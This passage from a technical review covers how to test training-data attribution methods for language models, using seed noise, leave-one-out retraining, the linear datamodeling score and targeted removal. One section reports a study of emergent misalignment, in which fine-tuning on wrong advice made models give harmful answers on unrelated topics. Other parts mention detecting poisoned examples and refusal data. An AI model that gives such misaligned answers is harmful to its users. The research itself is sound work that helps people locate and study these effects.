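Although the passage faded, the weights kept moving apart. At the end of training, the distance between an altered model and its twin was 44.1% of the distance between two models with different seeds. Keyboard characters changed the weights as much as prose did. Most of this change had little effect on behavior. Speck and Shepard mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose above the straight line between the losses of the two originals. The rise was 0.148 for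 an altered model and its twin, or 3.0% of the 4.93 rise for two models with different seeds. Weight distance is therefore a poor measure of an example's influence.

The drift also limits how much noise pairing can remove. Ten steps after the replacement, the training losses of an altered model and its twin differed by less than 0.0001. The difference was about 0.01 by step 300 and still about 0.0015 at the end, whatever the row had contained. At the end of training, one group of altered models differed from their twins by 0.052 on a passage they had never been trained on, in the same direction for all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift that the altered runs share. Simply comparing runs with and without the row would have suggested a larger effect on that passage than training on it had produced in other models.

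This study shows that an early example may have little effect on the finished model, which would leave attribution methods little to predict. It did not compute attribution scores, so it doesn't test any method. The result applies to one model size and to text that appeared once, about 2% of the way through training. A document that appears repeatedly or near the end of training could well have a larger effect.

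### Scores that change with the data order

Attribution scores also vary between training runs. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits in two ways, changing only the order of two examples. The same example received a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Reshuffling the data also produced inconsistent scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn.

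Their alternative, f-INE, measures an example's influence by how well a statistical test could tell, from the model's behavior on the query, whether training had included the example. It compares gradient similarities for batches with and without the example throughout a single training run. Panda and colleagues applied f-INE to Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on instructions that included 50 with answers slanted against Joe Biden. A separate test used 50 about abortion. Across three seeds, the scores varied 64% less, relative to their average size, than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. In the Biden test, f-INE also placed more than 60% of the slanted examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. Models trained on the slanted examples gave more negative answers than models trained without them, so the examples mattered as a group. However, Panda and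 colleagues did not check the scores by retraining without individual examples.

They also point out that an average over seeds can hide an important difference. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but removing the first is better for a developer who trains once, and removing the second is better for one who trains many times and keeps the best model.

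An attribution method can give stable scores and still be inaccurate. In K and Søgaard's experiments, the dot product of gradients was fairly stable when the data order changed, with correlations of 0.93 for digits and 0.65 for letters, but it was among the worst methods at finding poisoned examples.

Conclusions about groups seem to depend less on the seed than the ranks of individual documents do. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters on 236 short texts, half of them Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates. They computed MAGIC scores for five data orders. The ten most influential texts for questions about animal welfare were always advocates' edits, but the specific edits varied, and the most consistent one they list was in the top ten for four of the five orders. Each run also passed its own retraining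 check with a perfect rank correlation, so a check with one seed cannot measure how much the scores depend on the seed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports similar stability for whole domains of text in models with 160 and 410 million parameters, except in one run where training had gone wrong.

One individual score that does appear stable is self-influence, an example's influence on the model's loss on that same example. In *Make Every Example Count* (2023), self-influence rankings in two language models stayed similar when the initial weights, data order and batch size all changed. This stability is useful for finding unusual or mislabeled examples, but self-influence doesn't identify the source of an answer.

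### Two documents that state the same fact

Even unlimited seeds would not solve the problem of redundancy, as with the forty articles on Marie Curie. Suppose that either of two documents is enough to teach a fact. The model answers correctly with probability 0.9 if it trained on one or both documents, and 0.1 if it trained on neither. Each document's leave-one-out effect is exactly 0, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.8.

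A method that gave each document a score of 0.4 would fail a leave-one-out test here, even though its scores add up to the true joint effect. Each score is also the document's Shapley value, the average of the 0.8 it contributes if added first and the 0 it contributes if added second. K and Søgaard make the same argument with a classifier whose boundary barely moves when one point of a neighboring pair is removed but changes completely when both are.

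The opposite error occurs when an answer needs both documents. Suppose a query asks where a company's founder was born, and one document names the founder while the other gives the founder's birthplace. If the answer's probability is 0.9 with both documents and 0.1 otherwise, each leave-one-out effect is 0.8. Their sum is 1.6, twice the real effect of removing both.

Web text is often redundant. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence that appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Removing exact copies of a passage does not remove all the text from which a model could learn the same words. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), models pretrained again without any exact copy of certain passages could still complete some of them word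 for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the same for a model with a billion parameters. The models may have learned from similar text elsewhere in the corpus, or the passages may have been predictable.

A leave-one-out experiment can show that a document made a difference if the effect stands out across many paired runs. An effect near zero doesn't show that the document's content was unimportant, because another document may have supplied the same information. The experiment works best for small fine-tuning sets with little repetition, where each example is a measurable share of the training data. A developer who wants a model without some piece of knowledge has to remove every document that teaches it, and testing a prediction about the effect of that removal requires retraining without all of them at once.

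## Retraining on random subsets: the linear datamodeling score

Removing half of the training data changes a model far more than removing one example, so experimenters need fewer runs to measure the effect. To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they therefore train many models, each on a different random subset of the data, and check how well an attribution method predicts which models will do best on a query. They don't need to know in advance which documents matter, and the test covers every training example.

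### From datamodels to a test

The LDS grew out of the datamodel, the regression that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. Write $f(q;S)$ for the output on query $q$ of a model trained only on the subset $S$, and $\tau_i$ for the weight of example $i$. The fitted weights minimize

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i-f(q;S_j)\Big)^2+c\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\tau_i| .$$

The first term is the average squared error over $M$ retrained models. The second, in which $c$ is a constant, pushes the weights of unimportant examples to zero.

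Park and colleagues turned this regression into a test when they introduced TRAK. They kept the retrained models but replaced the fitted weights with the scores of the attribution method they wanted to check. They regard the datamodel as a kind of oracle. It does well on the test because its weights are fitted to the same sort of outcomes that the test uses.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of the examples.
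2. Train a new model on each subset with the original recipe. Repeat this with $R$ seeds and average the models' outputs on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains.
4. Rank the subsets by these sums, rank them again by the averaged outputs, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.
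5. Do the same for many queries and average the correlations.

So far, a positive score has marked a helpful example, so the output should be a quantity that rises as the model improves, such as the probability of the correct answer. Experimenters who use the loss instead have to reverse the sign.

Park and colleagues treat training as deterministic in their definition, which amounts to using one seed. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) included an average over seeds in the definition when they tested SOURCE in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. They drew 100 subsets and trained on each one 5, 10, 20 or 100 times, so a single test took 500 to 10,000 training runs. They then averaged the correlation over as many as 2,000 queries. Extra queries add little computation because the same retrained models serve all of them.

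### A worked example

Suppose the training set has four examples, and a method scores them A 5, B 2, C 1 and D −1. Each subset contains two examples, so there are six subsets. The outputs in the table are the probabilities of the correct answer after retraining on each subset.

| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Real output | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
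| A, C | 6 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| A, D | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| B, C | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| B, D | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 6 |
| C, D | 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 5 |

Four subsets are one place away from their predicted rank, so the squared differences between ranks add up to 4. The Spearman correlation for $n$ subsets without ties is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 4}{6\times 35}=0.886 .$$

No other set of scores could do better on these six outputs. Ranking AB above AD requires B to score higher than D, ranking AD above AC requires D to score higher than C, and ranking CD above BD requires C to score higher than B. These three conditions contradict each other. Even a datamodel fitted to the six outputs by least squares, with weights of about 0.68, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.03, ranks the subsets in the same order as the original scores and also gets 0.886. A linear datamodeling score below 1 may therefore come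 from noise in the outputs or from effects that are not additive, rather than from bad attribution.

The fitted weight of D is slightly positive, although the method gave it −1. The LDS can't determine which sign is right. Every subset has two examples, so adding 2 to all four scores raises every sum by 4 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the ranking either. A method can therefore get a perfect LDS even if its estimate of every effect is the wrong size and it scores harmful examples as helpful.

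Let $s_i$ be the attribution score of example $i$ and $t_i$ its true effect, and suppose that the effects add up and that there is no noise. For random subsets of a fixed size, the Pearson correlation between predicted and real outcomes then equals the correlation between $s_i$ and $t_i$ across the training examples. The Spearman correlation is usually close to this, so a score of 0.2 would mean that the attribution scores account for about 4% of the variance in the true effects.

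### Results for language models

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. TRAK predicted the outputs of the retrained models about as well as datamodels did, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Gradient similarity, representation similarity and earlier influence-function estimates all did much worse. A year later, Bae and colleagues reported that SOURCE, using six checkpoints, beat the existing methods on tasks that included text classification and language modeling. Its advantage was greatest for models that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training, both of which are usually true of language models.

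In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the inverse Hessian with random sampling. They start from the trained parameters and run noisy gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting point. At each step they record the loss on every training example and on the query. With the signs used here, an example's score is the covariance of its loss with the query's loss, so an example counts as helpful if parameter changes that raise its loss also tend to raise the query's loss. To a first approximation, this score is the damped influence function, with the strength of the penalty as the damping constant.

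They tested the method on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. EK-FAC scored 0.221 and gradient similarity 0.198, so the curvature correction improved the score by only 0.023. The Bayesian method scored 0.110. Each model made just one pass through about 2,048 sequences in batches of 256, or roughly eight updates, so the retrained models can't differ much from the pretrained one.

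In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) simulate the retraining and fit a sparse datamodel to the results. For each of 1,000 subsets, they train a small add-on that shifts the frozen model's predictions. The add-on has to improve predictions on examples in the subset while leaving those on other examples nearly unchanged. They then apply all 1,000 add-ons to a query, record how each changes the loss, and look for a small set of training examples that would explain the changes. For models they pretrained themselves, about 55 of the more than one million training examples have a nonzero score for a typical query.

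*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) tests an attribution method of the same name, which allows for interactions between examples, on a model with 50 million parameters and a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. The queries are entire benchmarks, such as the science questions of SciQ, rather than single texts. Averaged over five benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.361 for GRASP, 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK. The table includes only tests with a stated subset fraction, and gives GRASP's result on SciQ when half of the data is kept.

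| Source | Model and training | Data kept | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreer and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million parameters; fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 50% | EK-FAC 0.221; gradient similarity 0.198; Bayesian influence function 0.110 |
| Dagli and colleagues | Nanochat, 286 million parameters; pretraining on 2.7 billion tokens | 30% | STRIDE 0.158; LoGra 0.113 |
| Dagli and colleagues | Nanochat, 897 million parameters; pretraining on 10.9 billion tokens | 30% | STRIDE 0.160; LoGra 0.114 |
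| Min and colleagues | Transformer with 50 million parameters; pretraining on web text, SciQ questions as the query | 50% | GRASP 0.503; GRASP's additive scores alone 0.285 |

Most of these scores are low. The gradient-based methods seem to capture some of the real effects of training data, but if those effects are additive, the methods account for only a few percent of the variation between examples. Noise pushes the measured scores below the true ones, though probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

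Dagli and colleagues report pretraining results for STRIDE, including a score of 0.167 for their largest model, which has 1.38 billion parameters. These results would be the most impressive of the set if the ground truth came from full retraining. But pretraining 256 such models from scratch on 30% of the data would use about 77 times as many tokens as the original run, and would take roughly a year on the single H100 GPU they describe using. They may have used a shorter form of training for the ground truth, which would make the scores less direct evidence about pretraining.

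Correlations close to 1 are possible under narrower conditions. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, produced the perfect rank correlations in the study of animal-welfare edits, but the fine-tuning set was small and the predictions did not have to hold for other seeds. Each new query requires another backward pass through all of training, which takes at least as much computation as the training itself. This is practical for a brief fine-tuning run, but hardly for pretraining.

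### Why the scores are not comparable

GRASP's queries were probably easier to predict than STRIDE's, because averaging over the many questions in a benchmark removes some of the noise that affects the loss on a single text. The table therefore should not be read as a ranking with GRASP first and the Bayesian method last.

Papers even differ in the formula they use for the score. Park and colleagues rank the subsets for a single query. The formula that Kreer and colleagues give ranks the queries by their loss for a single subset, then averages over subsets. Some texts are harder to predict than others whatever the model trained on, so the ranking of queries depends largely on their difficulty. A method could therefore score well without predicting how a change in the training data affects any one query.

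Seed noise sets a ceiling on the score that differs between experiments. The formula of Vary and colleagues, applied with their estimate for GPT-2, gives a perfect method a score of about 0.85 with one run per subset and 0.96 with five. A score of 0.4 measured with one run may therefore reflect better attribution than a score of 0.43 measured with five. Researchers could divide each score by its ceiling, but estimating the ceiling requires training with several seeds.

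The number of subsets also matters, because the Spearman correlation between two unrelated rankings of $M$ subsets varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{M-1}$. That is 0.06 for 256 subsets, 0.10 for 100, and 0.5 for five. In their fine-tuning tests of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, Dagli and colleagues used 100 subsets for each of three instruction datasets but only five for a fourth, SafeRLHF. STRIDE scored between 0.161 and 0.243 on the first three datasets and 0.400 on SafeRLHF, while LoGra scored between 0.069 and 0.133 on the first three and 0.248 on SafeRLHF. Chance could account for much of this increase, even though the scores are averages over 500 queries, because all the queries share the same five subsets, which limits how much averaging reduces the noise.

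Kreer and colleagues repeated an image-classification experiment five times with new seeds, including all the retraining. Within each repetition, EK-FAC, gradient similarity and the Bayesian method got similar LDS values, but these values changed substantially from one repetition to the next. They conclude that either the LDS is not a reliable measure or influence functions in general do not capture the true effects of training examples. Their design may also be partly responsible. They trained only one model per subset, for one pass through the data, but computed the attribution scores on a model trained for eight passes. The scores therefore described a later stage of training than that of the models they were supposed to predict.

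The ranking of methods can also differ between experiments. TRAK was far more predictive than TracIn in Park and colleagues' tests, but less predictive in Min and colleagues' tests. However, Min and colleagues used a different version of TRAK, with five checkpoints instead of several separately trained models and gradients projected to only 128 dimensions. These changes reduce the compute required and probably make the method worse.

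### Sensitivity to settings

The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. On the Nanochat model with 286 million parameters, STRIDE scores 0.158 and LoGra 0.113. When Dagli and colleagues moved STRIDE's add-ons from a late layer to one about a third of the way through the network, its score fell to 0.086. Reducing the rank of the add-ons (the number of independent directions in which the add-ons can shift the predictions) from 32 to 4 lowered the score to 0.126. With a different penalty for changing unrelated predictions, it was 0.113, level with LoGra.

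They measured these variants on their test queries. If they also used those results to choose STRIDE's final settings, STRIDE had an advantage over the methods they ran with one fixed configuration. The comparison would be more informative if they tuned every method on one set of queries and retrained models, then compared them all on another.

In the image experiments, the Bayesian method's score was stable over a wide range of settings, as long as the sampling converged. On Pythia-14M, however, it depended heavily on the step size, the strength of the penalty and how much weight the sampler gave to the data. The reported 0.110 is the best result of a wide search, but it is half of EK-FAC's score, which Kreer and colleagues got without much tuning. They expect better samplers to close the gap.

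Damping deserves the same scrutiny because it affects both what an influence function estimates and how accurately it does so. Dagli and colleagues set LoGra's damping constant to 0.1 in a data-selection experiment and to 0.00001 in a search for leaked test questions. The constants aren't directly comparable because the two experiments used different curvature approximations, but the ablations cover only STRIDE, so they don't test how damping affects LoGra. A single low LDS can't show whether an influence function is a poor method or was run with the wrong damping constant.

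### When effects do not add up

Min and colleagues object to adding up scores in the first place, because a sum ignores redundancy between documents. The LDS itself doesn't require additive predictions. It needs only one predicted number per subset, and GRASP calculates this number with a penalty for redundancy:

$$\text{predicted value of } S=\sum_{i\in S}a_i-\kappa\,\Big\lVert\sum_{i\in S}u_i\Big\rVert^2 .$$

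Here $a_i$ is an ordinary attribution score, $u_i$ is a vector for the direction in which example $i$ pushes the model, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two examples each have $a=1$ and a vector of length 1, with $\kappa=0.25$. Either one alone has a value of $1-0.25=0.75$. If they push in the same direction, the combined vector has length 2 and the pair has a value of $2-0.25\times 4=1$, so the second example adds only 0.25. If they push at right angles, the pair has a value of 1.5, which is twice the value of one example, so there is no interaction.

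The penalty's form comes from a lower bound on how much one training step can improve the query's loss. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not a guarantee for a complete training run. In practice, they replace $u_i$ with a compressed summary of the model's final activations and prediction errors, split the penalty into several parts, and calibrate each part's weight on separate development experiments.

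Adding these parts raised the average correlation over the benchmarks from 0.086 to 0.360. This large improvement held up when the group retrained on 30 subsets with three seeds. GRASP had a correlation of 0.414 on SciQ (standard deviation 0.046), against 0.235 for the best other method. But not all of the improvement comes from interactions. One part of the penalty, which Min and colleagues found helps consistently, is the sum of the squared lengths of the individual vectors. This part is additive, since each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the subset. GRASP's additive scores are also a weak baseline, since TracIn, which adds up scores as well, had an average correlation twice as high as theirs.

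Interactions should matter less when the subsets are nearly identical. For SciQ, Min and colleagues varied the share of the data they kept and compared the full GRASP method with its additive scores alone.

| Data kept | Additive scores alone | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.292 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 80% | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 90% | 0.254 | 0.447 |
| 95% | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 99% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

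They explain the last row by saying that a 1% change is small enough for a first-order, additive approximation. That would explain why the two columns converge, but not why they converge at such a low value. If the additive assumption were the main problem, the additive scores should improve as the removals get smaller, but they do not.

Noise is a likely reason. If effects add up, the variance between random subsets is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so it is about 25 times smaller when experimenters keep 99% of the data than when they keep half. If Vary and colleagues used random halves for their GPT-2 estimate, keeping 99% instead would lower the ceiling for a perfect method with one run per subset from 0.85 to about 0.30. The individual entries for SciQ also look unreliable. BM25 had a correlation of −0.688 when Min and colleagues kept 95% of the data, and it is hard to see why counting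 shared words would rank the subsets almost backward, except by chance.

### Random halves and targeted removals

A developer who acts on attribution scores will usually remove a few chosen documents, not a random half of the corpus, so an LDS measured on random halves can be a poor guide to how well removing chosen documents will work.

If each of the forty articles that state Marie Curie's birthplace has an even chance of being in a subset, the chance that all forty are missing is about one in a trillion. If each subset keeps 30% of the data, the chance is still less than one in a million. Practically every retrained model will have been trained on the fact several times, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without it. A method could identify all forty articles correctly and gain almost nothing on the LDS.

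The opposite can also happen. Suppose one document raises the output on a query by 10 units, while half of 10,000 others raise it by 1 unit each and half lower it by 1 unit each, with additive effects and no noise. A method that finds the important document and scores all the others zero has a correlation of only 0.10 with the true effects. A method that scores the 10,000 correctly but gives the important document zero has a correlation of 0.995. The second method gets a much higher LDS because the small effects together have a hundred times the variance of the large one, but someone who wants to know where the answer came from should prefer the first.

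The LDS is thus a better test for questions about large parts of the data, such as which half of a corpus would be the better training set. Small random removals are closer to what a developer would do, but they need many more seeds and still miss most of the documents that matter for a given query.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, would judge attribution by its usefulness for pretraining decisions. They test whether it leads to data selection rules that, for the same total computation, beat less computationally demanding selection methods on a new corpus. Park and colleagues had already objected to tests of this kind in general, because the results may depend too much on the details of the task to be compared across settings. A selection rule can also fail because the attribution scores were inaccurate or because the idea drawn from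 them was wrong, and Matlin and colleagues themselves propose retraining small models to find out which.

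## Fine-tuning again without the top-ranked examples

Researchers can also test the kind of removal a developer would make. They rank the fine-tuning data by attribution score, remove the top $k$ examples, and fine-tune the original pretrained model again on the rest. If the model learned a behavior from those examples, the new model should show less of it. Removing any examples can change a model, so researchers also fine-tune separately without $k$ random examples and without $k$ examples chosen by a simpler method, then compare the results. They repeat each run with several seeds. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), which introduced LoGra, used this design on GPT-2 and called it a brittleness test.

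The signal is much larger than in the tests with random subsets, because the removed examples should all affect the output in the same direction. Suppose the true effects add up and follow a bell curve centered on zero. Removing the 300 most helpful of 4,656 examples would then change the output about 34 times as much as removing a typical random 300. If the attribution scores had a correlation of only 0.2 with the true effects, removing the 300 top-scored examples would still change it about seven times as much. A method with a low LDS can therefore still do well here, and a few seeds may be enough to show it.

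### Perplexity and accuracy after removal

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to study which pretraining documents a model relies on for simple mathematics. They first checked the scores by fine-tuning. They also wanted to know whether scores computed from the loss would predict changes in accuracy. Influence functions can't use accuracy directly because it jumps when an answer flips from right to wrong and so has no useful gradient.

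In each experiment they fine-tuned a model, computed the influence of every training example on 50 validation examples, and removed the top $k$. They did the same with TracIn, using only the final checkpoint, which reduces it to a dot product of gradients. They then fine-tuned again five times for each method and value of $k$. They measured the result on the same 50 validation examples, so the test doesn't show how the removals affect similar text in general.

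The first experiment used GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and three passes through WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. The other two used a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model and a single pass, one through 8,000 questions from DROP, a reading test that can require counting or subtraction, and the other through 10,000 multiple-choice reading questions from RACE. Higher perplexity or lower accuracy means that removing the examples did more damage.

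| Dataset and measure | Examples removed | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 50 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 150 | 22.10 | 22.25 | 22.73 |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP, accuracy | 500 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DROP, accuracy | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DROP, accuracy | 1,500 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
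| DROP, accuracy | 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE, accuracy | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RACE, accuracy | 1,500 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,500 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On WikiText-2, removing the 50 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest raised perplexity slightly more than removing TracIn's top 300. Removing EK-FAC's top 300 raised perplexity by 0.90 more than removing 300 random examples did, compared with 0.30 for TracIn's top 300. The variation between seeds was at most 0.06, too little to explain the difference. The 0.90 increase is still only a 4% rise in perplexity from removing 6% of the data.

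Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) ran nearly the same test in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, with the same model, dataset and numbers of removed examples, and with five seeds. Across this test and an LDS test, EK-FAC did best among the methods that can scale to billions of parameters.

Ruis and colleagues also report an experiment with the lowest-ranked examples. At $k=300$, perplexity was 23.32 for EK-FAC, 23.94 for TracIn and 24.85 for random selection, again in the expected order. Puzzlingly, the random baseline starts at 27.40 for $k=50$ and falls as $k$ grows, whereas in the first experiment it stays near 22.1. The caption of the accompanying plot describes retaining the top examples, so $k$ may be the number of examples kept. That would explain why perplexity is so high and why it falls with $k$, but the experiment would then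 test training on the best examples rather than removing the worst.

On DROP, removing the examples ranked highest by either method lowers accuracy clearly more than random removal does, but the two methods are close to each other. Ruis and colleagues describe EK-FAC's advantage over TracIn as significant for every $k$ except 1,000, where the two are level. This looks optimistic given the reported spreads, which are 0.05 and 0.06 with 2,000 examples removed. If these are standard deviations over the five runs, the difference of 0.05 between the means is only about 1.4 standard errors. On RACE, EK-FAC has the lowest mean accuracy for every $k$, and TracIn is significantly below random removal only once. Results on RACE varied a lot between runs, which Ruis and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

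They suggest that the curvature correction mattered less in the accuracy experiments because the model made only one pass through the data. The longer a model trains, the more the shape of the loss determines an example's effect on the final model. The model, task and measure also changed, so these experiments can't isolate the reason. But in their LDS test, Kreer and colleagues also found only a small gain from the curvature correction after one pass.

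Ruis and colleagues note that nobody knows in advance how many examples must be removed before an answer changes, and that influence functions estimate the effect of removing one example, not hundreds. They therefore treat a significant drop in accuracy as evidence for the scores, but don't count the lack of a drop against them.

### Which bad advice causes emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all the bad examples contribute equally to this effect. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, for one pass on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and repeated the experiment with automotive and educational advice. They trained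 only small adapters added to the model's layers.

Another language model scored the answers to 44 test questions from 0 to 9, and Paulo and colleagues counted scores below 3 as misaligned. They built the query by sampling answers from the misaligned model and weighting each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question, so that the query reflects what separates harmful answers from harmless ones rather than what they share, such as being in English. They fine-tuned 12 times on each version of the data, using four initializations and three data orders.

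The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the top-ranked 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the bottom-ranked 20% raised it to almost 55%. Repeating some of the remaining examples so that every model trained for the same number of steps made almost no difference. A query built from half of the test questions worked about as well on the full set, so the scores were not just fitted to the test questions.

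Removing the top 20% has little effect because the rest of the advice is also harmful, and even a random 5% of the data produces about as much misalignment as the full set. Differences between examples are easier to see when the model trains on only a few of them. Compared with a model trained on a random tenth of the data, one trained on the top-ranked tenth was about 20 percentage points more misaligned, and one trained on the bottom tenth was about 20 points less misaligned. For the tenths in between, misalignment mostly rose with rank. Part of this difference may come from how well the models learned to give bad advice, since training on the bottom 20% also lowered the rate of bad answers to career questions from about 95% to just under 80%.

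Paulo and colleagues then compared the attribution scores with WildGuard, a classifier that rates text for harm without looking at the model being trained. Removing the 20% of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change misalignment, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC did noticeably worse, yet removing EK-FAC's top 20% lowered misalignment slightly more. The attribution scores seem to contain information about which harmful examples matter most. EK-FAC was only slightly better than the cosine similarity of gradients, which fits the explanation based on single-pass training.

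What makes an example influential is less clear. One top-ranked answer tells a paralegal that the programming language Go is useful only for games and that COBOL would be better. One bottom-ranked answer merely recommends a beginner's course to an engineer who had asked for an advanced one. Ratings of how wrong and how overconfident the advice was correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by attribution score.

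Ten other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also became misaligned. In all of them, removing the top 20% of examples by gradient similarity left less misalignment than removing the bottom 20%. However, the rankings differed between models. Scores from two seeds of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. For most pairs of different models, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.6 on automotive advice, and on the other two datasets it was sometimes negative. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using other models' scores, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something about the particular model, which a score based only on the text could not do.

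### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from removal in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples of general instructions and answers. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Their query was the average log-probability of short refusals to 300 such questions. They used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples (2.5%) predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most.

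Luo and colleagues then deleted each group or doubled its weight in the loss. To first order, these changes should have equal and opposite effects, but no such pattern appeared. The effects were unstable, did not reliably exceed those of random groups, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights or group sizes of 800 and 3,200 did not help.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using only the largest model. On all five benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, deleting random examples reduced safe behavior more than deleting the top-ranked examples, which were predicted to encourage refusal. On HarmBench, for instance, the safety score was 0.841 with all the data, 0.825 without the top-ranked examples and 0.806 without the random ones.

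Replacing the answers in the same examples had a much larger effect. Luo and colleagues kept each instruction but swapped its answer for a generic statement saying that the model could not answer. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Rewritten examples predicted to encourage abstention | Rewritten examples predicted to discourage abstention |
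|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.632 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.493 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

Replacing the answers with statements of compliance reduced abstention, again by more than doing the same to random examples. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find examples a developer can use to change a behavior, even when deleting or reweighting those examples has little effect.

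The rewriting results show that the selected instructions are relevant to abstention. Many of them concern questions that are hard or impossible to answer, so teaching a model to decline them should affect similar questions more than teaching it to decline random requests. The sign of the score seems to matter little when choosing which examples to rewrite. On the smallest model, selecting the examples with the largest scores in either direction worked about as well as EK-FAC's signed ranking, and both did better than TRAK or gradient similarity. As the researchers acknowledge, these results do not support the prediction about removal, because a rewritten answer has a different gradient from the one that the attribution score describes.

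### Why the results differ

One likely explanation is that the behaviors have different origins. Before fine-tuning on bad advice, OLMo gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time, so the misalignment must come from the 5,900 examples. Facts planted during fine-tuning also come from the fine-tuning data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a test in which some training examples state false facts, such as naming Canada where the correct answer is Italy. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retraining reduced the false answers, and the reduction was larger when attribution methods ranked the examples than when the baselines did.

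A chatbot's general habits may come from pretraining, or from thousands of examples that each contribute a little. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tested seven such habits in OLMo 3 7B, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the top 10% or 25% of about 25,000 fine-tuning examples, as ranked by EK-FAC, by a language model that read each example, or by methods based on activations. This rarely worked better than removing examples at random, except for refusals. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of them all did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

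All seven habits except refusal also became more common after fine-tuning on only coding or reasoning problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of them as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning in a chat format brings out that persona. If so, no small group of fine-tuning examples causes the habits, and removing the examples ranked highest by even a perfect attribution method would have little effect. The leave-one-out effects would be close to zero for the same reason as with the forty articles on Marie Curie.

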